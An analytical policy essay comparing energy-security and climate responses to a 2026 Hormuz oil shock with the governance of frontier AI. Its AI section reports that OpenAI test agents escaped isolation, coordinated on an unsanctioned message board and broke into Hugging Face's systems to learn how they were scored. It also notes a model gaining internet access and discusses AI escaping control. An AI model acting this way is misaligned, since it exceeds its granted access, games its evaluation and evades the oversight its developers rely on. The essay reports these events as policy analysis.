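The IEA published its *World Energy Outlook 2026* in November, during the COP31 conference in Antalya, which failed to adopt its 35% electricity goal. Yet 25 countries had announced new policies to promote electrification since February, according to Xinhua's *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (2026). Fatih Birol, who heads the IEA, said these countries had decided to "build energy at home" instead of importing it. More than 4 billion people live in countries that get over 30% of their oil through the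 Strait of Hormuz.

Free riding hardly matters here because a country that replaces imported oil with its own solar power gets most of the security benefit itself, even if no other country does the same. It can also act without waiting for Saudi Arabia to accept a negotiated text.

But a government that funds chargers and power lines because it fears another blockade is still showing political will, even though its motive is energy security rather than climate. The spread of solar among Pakistani households is closer to an example of technology spreading without political will, although the panels were cheap because Germany, China and others had subsidised the industry for decades.

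Countries seeking energy security also have reason to use any fuel they have at home, which may be sunlight in Pakistan but coal in India. Gulf producers have responded to the closure by planning pipelines that could carry about 7 million barrels of oil a day around the strait. Ghauri notes that 50 countries set records for imports of Chinese solar panels in March 2026, but buyers also had reason to hurry because China was about to end a tax rebate on panel exports on 1 April.

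In the IEA's "Additional Response Case", in which governments respond more strongly to the crisis, the world uses 97 million barrels of oil a day in 2035, compared with just over 101 million under stated policies. It also uses over 300 billion cubic metres less gas. These reductions would avoid roughly 1.3 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, or between 3% and 4% of today's fossil emissions, far less than the 45% cut on UNEP's path. Evans reports that the IEA's main scenarios changed little from the previous year, despite the shock.

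### What followed the shocks of 1973 and 2022

After the 1973 oil crisis, France built nuclear reactors, but Denmark, which had made most of its electricity from oil, switched its power stations largely to coal. Both wanted to depend less on imported oil, and the technology they chose determined how their emissions changed. The world's fossil emissions stopped growing for about two years, but by 1979 they were roughly 15% higher than in 1973. As oil became cheaper in the mid-1980s, governments lost interest in saving it. The United States, for example, loosened the fuel economy standard for cars that Congress had introduced in 1975.

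In 2022 Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut Europe's gas supply. Coal power in the EU rose by about 7% that year, then fell by about a quarter in 2023 as wind and solar output grew and demand stayed low. Heat pump sales jumped in 2022 but dropped over the next two years as gas prices came down and some governments cut subsidies. European buyers also outbid poorer countries for LNG. Jones and colleagues count the resulting rise in electricity prices among the causes of Pakistan's solar boom.

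The IEA now suggests that global CO2 emissions may have peaked in 2025. Similar forecasts have followed earlier shocks. In 2022 the agency expected fossil fuel use to peak within five years, which could still happen. A year later, Carbon Brief concluded from the agency's data that CO2 emissions could peak as soon as 2023, but they kept rising.

The case for a peak is stronger this time because solar panels, batteries and electric cars are much cheaper than in 2022, let alone 1973. A family that drives less because petrol is expensive can go back to its old habits when the price falls, while one that buys an electric car will probably keep it for years. If most of this year's drop in oil use came from people cutting back, emissions will rise again once the strait reopens.

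## Advanced AI: how quickly governments have acted

Many governments responded to the oil shock within months. Advanced AI had its own shock in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Five months later, Congress has not passed a law on the most capable AI models. Other governments had settled most of their binding rules before the break-in.

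### What governments are asked to limit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts its dangers by cause. People can misuse a model, for example to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. A model can be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Systemic risks, such as mass unemployment or a few companies gaining too much power, can arise even if every model works as designed.

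Many developers worry particularly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, with less and less human involvement. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI now does most of the programming at the leading developers, though four years earlier it could hardly program at all.

Competition makes all these risks worse, because a company that spends longer on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. A safety tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a system safer. A law can impose this tax on every developer in a country.

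### The record so far

| Measure | Applies from | Binding on developers? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | August 2023 | Yes, for public services | Regulators can keep a service off the market |
| Summit declarations | 2023–2026 | No | None |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Yes | Fines, possible since August 2026 |
| California's frontier law | January 2026 | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation |
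| UN panel and dialogue | 2026 | No | None |
| White House accord | September 2026 | No | None |
| New York's frontier law | January 2027 | Yes | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes | Fines |

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to name the level of risk at which they would stop developing a model. The hosts in Paris called their February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave safety less time. The United States and Britain did not sign its declaration, which Perlo (2025) called "watery" in *After Paris*. The latest summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, also ended with a voluntary declaration.

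In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. The panel summarises research without recommending policies, and governments in the dialogue make no binding decisions. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

### Laws in Europe, China and two American states

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft covered particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had almost nothing on general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while legislators were still working on the draft, and they then added a chapter on general-purpose models. The same institutions were handling the same bill, so the new technology is the most likely reason for the change.

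Under that chapter, a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations normally has to test it for severe risks, reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine offenders up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. It postponed those for AI built into products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The technical standards were late, and the Commission said that companies couldn't comply without them. In 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The amendment didn't delay the duties for frontier models, so it is weaker evidence of retreat on frontier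 AI than the headlines suggested.

China acted faster. Its regulators published draft rules for generative AI less than five months after ChatGPT appeared and began applying them in August 2023. Companies must pass a security review before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The review deals largely with political content, and the rules exempt models that companies use only internally. For dangers such as loss of control, China relies mainly on voluntary guidance.

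California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. A year later he signed a milder one, which requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, follow their published plans and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's law requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. Neither state limits how capable a model may be.

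### Washington's drafts and the White House accord

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results for the largest AI models with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That spring, House Republicans voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, in the same bill that repealed most of the Inflation Reduction Act. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order itself can't cancel them.

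Congress has since sought a deal that would place federal duties on companies and take some powers from states. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats rejected it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

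Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Members of Congress had by then introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development*).

These drafts are evidence of concern in both parties, but not yet of political will. Members of Congress still disagree about what states should give up, and none has had to vote for a rule that would hold back an American company.

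On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, which could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

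### What companies have done without a law

For two weeks in August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company said the second pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

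On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that a company demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *People must remain in control of the future* presents such limits as part of the purpose of building AI. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

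They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(loss)

The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next. If p is always one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words. If p is always one half, the perplexity is 2. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

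Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but doubted that loss could serve as a limit by itself. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and keep making its models more capable in that later stage.

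Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei proposes a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference between the two waits gives a rough idea of how much more delay a company will accept if its competitors have to accept it too.

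Outsiders have difficulty checking such promises. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible commercial reason, but readers cannot test the conclusions without the evidence.

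Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all. Karpf notes that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader loses less than its rivals if everyone slows down, although that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### The antitrust obstacle

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four chatbot subscribers sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement that would lower the value of subscriptions (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

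American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to offer customers less. Safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The subscribers still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay may not count as one.

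The plaintiffs don't object if a company slows down by itself or asks Congress for regulation. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between companies, or at least enable them. Pachocki's version may also be easier to defend, since each company would adopt the limits individually. But a company that slows down alone bears the whole safety tax, which an agreement was meant to avoid. In July, employees of several leading developers had already warned of "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down unilaterally.

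### What the incidents of 2026 changed

METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

The clearest changes were inside companies. OpenAI rewrote its safety rules after the summer's incidents and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. If the state wins, the case could change developers' behaviour without any new law.

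The incidents may also have influenced the White House. The administration revoked Biden's reporting rule in January 2025 but signed a safety accord twenty months later. By then the models had become far more capable and had caused visible trouble. Since the president was the same, this is some evidence that technology can change what politicians are willing to do. In September the administration also took steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

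The incidents did not lead to a federal requirement to report accidents, admit outside inspectors or stop training. The EU also kept its postponement, which took effect in the same month as the break-in.

### Climate and AI on the same clock

Climate scientists met in Villach, Austria, in 1985 and warned governments that greenhouse gases could cause unprecedented warming. Hundreds of researchers and executives gave a comparable warning about AI in May 2023, when they signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

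| First step of its kind | Climate, years after 1985 | AI, years after 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Law aimed at the problem | 5 (Finland's carbon tax, 1990) | 2 (EU duties for frontier models, 2025) |
| International scientific panel | 3 (1988) | 3 (2026) |
| Treaty | 7 (1992) | 1 (Council of Europe convention, opened for signature in 2024) |
| Binding international limits | 12 to agree, 20 to take effect | None |

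Measured in years, governments have moved faster on AI than on climate, but the comparison depends on the starting dates. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, counts from an earlier Villach meeting in 1980 and concludes that the climate panel took nearly a decade to launch. Researchers also warned about advanced AI well before 2023, and the EU proposed its law in 2021. The AI treaty is also weak. It sets out general principles, lets each government decide how to apply them to private companies, and sets no limit on models' capabilities.

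AI also changes much faster than the climate. METR measures a model's abilities by the length of the software tasks it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Over a delay of m months, it therefore grows by a factor of

2^(m/7)

If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about fivefold (2^(16/7)) during the EU's 16-month postponement. With a doubling time of four months, which fitted the newest models in METR's data better, it grows 16-fold. Delaying cuts in CO2 emissions by 16 months adds about 58 billion tonnes at today's rate, or roughly 0.03°C of warming on UNEP's figures.

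Longer tasks don't translate directly into more danger. The trend may also have changed since 2025, and if so, it has probably steepened. METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

### Is the caution reasonable?

Legislators who act early have to guess what they are regulating. The EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act largely left out the technology that now worries people most. Scientists also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Perlo contrasts Yoshua Bengio, who considers AI a possible threat to humanity's existence, with Yann LeCun, who called such claims "complete B.S." Strict rules could delay new medicines or favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. Amodei, who wants faster action, concedes that governments have grave powers and are usually right not to use them hastily.

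Perlo replies that climate negotiators began work before scientists had reached a strong consensus, and that governments could at least draft an AI agreement now, ready for use if the risks become concrete. Amodei's main complaint is that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in that time AI can go from a toy to a system that surpasses experts in most fields. Companies have also asked for oversight for years. In 2023 OpenAI called for strong public control of the most powerful systems but warned against applying the same standards to weaker ones. More recently it asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

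Uncertainty is a stronger reason to avoid fixed limits on capability than to avoid requiring incident reports and outside audits. Reports and audits cost little compared with training a frontier model, and they would give legislators the information they lack. Congress has not required them in the more than three years since the 2023 warning.

AI industry money has funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, in the year before he co-wrote the proposal for limits. He could consistently support both if he wants one national standard, but the fund's campaigns can also weaken the states that already have rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed.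 Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though he considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate".

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans favoured keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. People elsewhere are often more enthusiastic about AI. Ipsos found in 2024 that 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Even in the United States, worried voters have put limited pressure on politicians. Smith notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the 2026 midterm campaigns, so members of Congress could put off regulation for another year with little fear of losing their seats over it.

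## Whether the climate pattern would hold for AI

Governments that did little about the climate still got some help from cheaper solar panels and batteries. Governments can't count on similar help with AI, because the capability they may want to limit is itself getting cheaper. In some other respects, AI looks easier to govern than the climate, at least for now.

### How the two problems compare

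| | Climate change | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | Billions of people and companies in every country | The few companies that can train frontier models, and anyone who gets a copy |
| Who gains from delay | Fossil fuel producers, and people who would have to pay for the switch | Developers, their investors and chipmakers, and people waiting for better models |
| How visible the harm is | Scientists measure emissions and temperatures | No agreed measure of risk exists, and companies hold much of the evidence |
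| Whether it is reversible | Partly, by removing CO2 at great expense | Hardly at all, once a dangerous model has spread |
| How easy it is to check compliance | Countries can't easily hide how much fuel they burn | Countries can't easily hide a huge data centre, but they can hide what it computes |
| How the damage arrives | Mostly gradually, with some tipping points | Gradually for fraud or lost jobs, perhaps suddenly for loss of control |

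The main advantage AI governance has over climate governance is the small number of actors. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that a few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. An agreement could start with just the United States and China, each bringing in its allies, whereas any of nearly 200 countries can block a decision at a climate conference.

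But two rivals may find it harder to agree than many countries with less at stake. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* suggests that the United States and China may be less willing to regulate themselves on AI than on climate, because each fears giving the other an advantage. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* adds that private companies now control much of the research and data, and that most governments worry about driving innovation abroad.

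In *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023), Steve Newman, a software engineer who helped create what became Google Docs, listed similarities and differences between the two problems. One difference favours AI governance, because many AI developers say openly that their work could be dangerous, which few people in the fossil fuel industry did for most of the climate debate. Another makes AI harder to govern. A government can celebrate a new wind farm, but success in AI safety often means that nothing happened, which leaves a government nothing to show the public. Even visible projects can bring little political reward, as when the battery factories built under the Inflation Reduction Act earned the Biden administration little credit.

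Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and sorts them by how hard they would be to reverse. The five that are almost impossible to reverse are all technical, and include better training methods and the release of a dangerous model. Three of the four that Barnett considers reversible are political, such as companies' influence over governments. A country that lacks political will in 2026 may find it in 2029, but by then technical developments may have made its preferred policy unworkable.

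The order of events is similar in climate policy, where late action means more warming. But a government that acts late can still prevent the next tenth of a degree of warming. Newman thinks most AI risks also grow step by step, with one big exception, the point at which an AI system could escape human control. Nobody knows where that point is, so no one can set a target just short of it. Barnett concludes that governments should act early. An opponent could reply that the same uncertainty would justify acting early against almost any technology, which is why it matters so much how burdensome the early measures are.

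### Cheaper AI spreads the capability

Better training methods and data let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, meaning fewer calculations. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues as the standard source on this. That study found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. If chip prices stay the same, training a model that costs $100 million today will after four years cost

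$100 million ÷ 3⁴ ≈ $1.2 million

Only a small number of companies and governments would spend $100 million on a model, but thousands of companies, universities and criminal groups could afford to spend $1.2 million.

The true rate is very uncertain. MIRI's own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 found a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and 50-fold. According to Epoch AI, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) implies a lower rate of about 2.2-fold for large models.

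| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost of the $100 million model after one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | $45 million | $4 million |
| 3-fold | $33 million | $1.2 million |
| 10-fold | $10 million | $10,000 |
| 60-fold | $1.7 million | $8 |

The last figure is absurd, so a 60-fold fall can hardly continue for four years. Even at the lowest rate, though, the cost would fall 96% in four years, a drop that took solar panels more than thirty.

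Part of the disagreement is about where the savings come from. In the experiments behind the lowest estimate, a modern model design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one in small training runs, but 26 times less in runs 30 times as large. If efficiency gains depend on scale, someone with a small budget benefits less from them than the table suggests. A limit on compute would also slow some of the progress that undermines it. But the study extrapolated its results to about 100,000 times the compute of its largest experiments, and it didn't test the effect of better data. Small developers can also train a model on the answers of a larger one. Epoch AI reports that in one early case this preserved 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the compute.

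More recent data suggest the older estimates may be too low. METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. But loss doesn't measure the cost of a fixed capability, and larger training runs may explain some of the change.

Most people who want a powerful model don't need to train one, because some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 3 December 2026, the best of these was 93 days behind the best closed models, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Barry found a lag of six to seven months for hacking and other cybersecurity skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A criminal can therefore get the best hacking abilities six to seven months late without spending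 anything on training.

Running a model is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and that prices for other abilities fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running one takes only a few. The largest open models are about a terabyte each, small enough to fit on a portable drive.

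Climate policy has a milder version of this problem. Fracking made American oil and gas cheaper, which encouraged people to burn more of both, although cheap gas also replaced a lot of coal. Cheap AI helps hospitals and schools as well as criminals, and it lets universities run safety experiments that only large companies could once afford. But it does not replace a more dangerous product the way cheap gas replaced coal.

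### What this does to rules based on compute

Governments have used training compute to decide which models to regulate because they can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is 10²⁵ calculations, and President Biden's order used 10²⁶. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls such thresholds imperfect because they set a sharp cutoff for a risk that rises continuously.

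A fixed compute threshold also exempts more capable models every year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer could use 10²⁵ calculations to match a model that needed 8.1 × 10²⁶ four years earlier. The earlier model would have used about eight times the American threshold, but the later one would not exceed even the lower European threshold.

At the same time, the threshold covers more and more models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ calculations. Regulators who never changed the threshold would therefore supervise many ordinary models while missing some that are as dangerous as the ones they first meant to cover.

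The European Commission would have to cut the EU's compute threshold by two thirds every year to keep covering the same capability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the EU allowed for such changes by letting the Commission revise the threshold without the full approval of Parliament. Each cut would extend the rules to smaller companies, which can make a more sympathetic case to legislators than OpenAI can.

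The same trend would make inspection harder, because satellites can spot a building with 10,000 chips but not 12 chips in a cupboard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that a model requiring 10,000 advanced chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later if the requirement fell threefold each year. At that rate, it would need about 120 in 2026 and a single chip around 2030. At Epoch AI's tenfold rate, one chip would have been enough by 2026.

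Barnett thinks some limits on research would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. Under the agreement Barnett describes, countries would ban training above a threshold, gather chips in monitored data centres and limit research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors might regularly interview leading researchers about their work. Few democracies would accept this today, and climate policy has never required anything similar. But the mathematics supports Barnett, since a compute limit without research limits would probably last a few years at most, unless the efficiency gains depend on scale.

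Kaplan discusses a limit on pretraining loss, which would not erode in this way because it applies to the result of the training, however much compute is used. But, as Kaplan objects, companies can still improve models in later training, and an inspector would need access to the model.

### Could safety become cheaper too?

The AI equivalent of solar power would be a method that gets cheaper as more developers use it, either for making AI safer or for checking that others follow the rules. A cheaper method would lower the safety tax. In the earlier free-riding example, a lower cost also reduced the penalty needed to make everyone take part, so even a modest drop in cost could make a weak agreement workable.

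New methods can also create political will. Newman gives the example of watermarking, which hides a mark in AI-generated text or pictures. Legislators can require watermarks once a robust technique exists, but until then they have little to vote for.

Newman doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI, the way solar power became cheaper than coal power. That seems too pessimistic for some kinds of safety, since customers will pay for an AI agent that doesn't delete their files or leak their passwords. But it seems right for a model's refusal to help a stranger design a pathogen, which resembles carbon removal in that customers gain almost nothing personally from it. Cheaper methods would make this kind of safety easier to require, but most companies still wouldn't provide it voluntarily.

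Newman also expects the dollar cost of safety measures to be trivial compared with the trillions needed for clean energy, but sets aside the cost of delay, which may be most of the safety tax. Suppose testing a new model costs $20 million and takes two months, and the model would earn $100 million a month (all invented figures). Waiting would then cost up to $200 million. Halving the price of testing would save $10 million, while halving the time would save up to $100 million. Much of the loss from waiting is business that goes to competitors, so a law that makes every developer wait would lower the tax for each of them without any new technology.

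### Why safety might not follow a learning curve

Solar panels became cheaper because factories made huge numbers of nearly identical ones. If auditors examine 20 frontier models a year, they will have done 100 audits by the end of the fifth year, compared with 20 after the first, so the total will have doubled about 2.3 times. If the cost of an audit falls 20% with each doubling, as it did for solar panels, an audit will then cost about 40% less. That is a useful saving, but much smaller than the fall in the cost of solar power.

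Even that may be optimistic, because the models keep changing. Nuclear builders saved money only when they repeated a reactor design they had already built, and every frontier model is in some ways the first of its kind. A solar panel has to produce the same electricity today as in 1980, but a test that was good enough for last year's model may miss what this year's can do. Testing the newest model well enough to be confident in it could therefore become more expensive even if each individual test gets cheaper.

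Verification equipment has better prospects. Barnett wants new AI chips to include tamper-resistant devices that report the chips' location. Chipmakers sell AI chips by the million, so if each one carries the same device, the device's cost could fall much as the cost of solar panels did. It would also add little to the price of a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The difficulty is security, because the tools for telling from outside whether chips are training a model or just running one would have to withstand attacks by governments. Barnett notes that these tools are still prototypes.

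Safety software may not need a learning curve, because once someone has written a program that reliably detects a misbehaving model, others can copy it for almost nothing. But developers who expect to copy it have little reason to pay for the research, just as most countries left the early solar subsidies to Japan and Germany. Public money would therefore probably do more good funding research than funding many repetitions of the same test.

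### Creating a market for safety

Standards, government purchasing and guaranteed purchases all helped make clean technologies cheaper or could have, and governments could use all three for AI safety.

With a common standard, auditors and toolmakers can sell the same product to every AI developer. Similarly, once the Montreal Protocol set a schedule for cutting CFCs, chemical companies knew there would be a market for substitutes. But someone has to write the standard first, and the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI partly because the technical standards were late.

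Governments could also buy AI only from developers that pass outside tests, and could make the tests harder with each round of contracts, as the United States did with early solar panels. This often requires no new law. It has less effect when other customers buy far more than the government does, because a developer can sell them a version that hasn't been through the tests.

A guaranteed purchase is a promise to pay for something that doesn't exist yet. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, payable only if companies produced vaccines that met a set standard and poorer countries wanted them. Governments could make a similar offer for a chip monitor that survives attack by expert hackers. Such an offer would work less well for "a safe model", because nobody can yet specify what would count as one.

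The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) draws on carbon trading and suggests that permit auctions could pay for auditors and AI infrastructure in poorer countries. The EU's carbon market began with too many permits, but the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47% since 2005, or roughly 3% a year. If AI permits covered training compute, regulators would have to withdraw two thirds of them every year just to hold capability steady.

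Trading also assumes that one unit of harm can offset another. A tonne of CO2 from Poland warms the planet as much as a tonne from Spain, so it doesn't matter which country cuts it. But a careful AI developer in one country doesn't make up for a reckless one elsewhere. The auctions may still be a good way to raise money for audits, but a simple fee would raise it too.

### A scientific panel for AI

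The most common climate-inspired proposal is an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises research for governments. Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line. That makes the findings hard for any government to disown, but a full round of reports takes five to seven years.

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, argue that no single body can do this job for AI. Their paper came out of a workshop run by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University's Martin School. They point out that companies often own the best evidence and guard it closely, and that much of the newest research hasn't been peer reviewed. Many governments also worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers. A panel limited to catastrophic risks would seem irrelevant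 to them, while a broader one would be slower and have more to argue about.

A five-year reporting cycle would be too slow for AI. At METR's older rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow almost 400-fold between one report and the next. Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed that the UN produce a broad report with governments closely involved, and that independent scientists publish a narrower one on advanced AI at least once a year.

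The independent *International AI Safety Report* has continued, and the UN now has its own panel of 40 experts on AI. Governments don't negotiate the UN panel's text line by line, as they do with the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, so the panel can work faster than the IPCC, but governments can also ignore its findings more easily.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington that opposes most climate regulation, rejects the idea of an IPCC for AI in *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*. The paper cites critics who accuse the IPCC of exaggerating risks, encouraging groupthink and letting governments fill author teams with allies. The institute also fears that a panel for AI could lead to government approval of models before release.

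Part of this criticism has some support from inside the process. Ireland's representative on the expert panel for the first international AI report complained that its tone was "excessively negative". But Pouget and colleagues mention that the IPCC has been accused of the opposite, being too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. Both accusations are reasons to publish dissenting views and choose authors openly, but neither shows that governments would be better informed without a panel. The fear of pre-release approval looks misplaced, because the UN panel can't recommend policies and the senators who drafted a power to block unsafe models in 2026 didn't need a panel to suggest it.

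A scientific panel on AI, similar to the IPCC, would be inexpensive and worth having, but the climate record suggests it would do little by itself to speed up action. The IPCC began work in 1988, and emissions are still near their peak.

### Pledges and trade penalties

A Paris-style agreement would let each country choose its own AI commitments. The *Harvard International Review* argues that this would attract many countries, including some that would refuse a binding treaty, and that even a weak agreement could help the United States and China get used to working together. But it also lists familiar faults: governments can promise too little, and they hesitate to criticise others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures.

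Pledges would probably achieve less for AI than they have for the climate. Much of the progress after the Paris Agreement came from cheaper clean technology, which often let countries meet weak targets with little effort. Falling costs in AI would instead make pledges harder to keep. AI pledges would also be harder to check because they would lack a common unit. Anyone can compare a promised 40% cut in emissions with the actual result, but almost any conduct could count as developing AI responsibly.

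Josephine Schwab, who leads an AI governance research team at Arcadia Impact, prefers the Montreal Protocol as a model. Schwab suggests making specific capability tests legally binding, so that a developer can't release a model that crosses a set threshold without meeting further conditions. Schwab also suggests that any international agreement should penalise withdrawal, for example through limits on market access or legal liability. Schwab concedes that such tests have been hard to set because the technology changes quickly.

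Capability tests would avoid much of the trouble with compute thresholds, because a model trained with less compute can still fail them. But tests come after training, when copies of the model already exist, so a rule about release comes too late if the danger is theft or misuse inside the company. The Montreal Protocol's schedule worked partly because substitutes were being developed. The closest thing to a substitute for advanced AI is narrower AI, such as a model that designs drugs but can't write software attacks. Barnett's plan would allow narrower AI and the continued use of existing models that are not dangerous.

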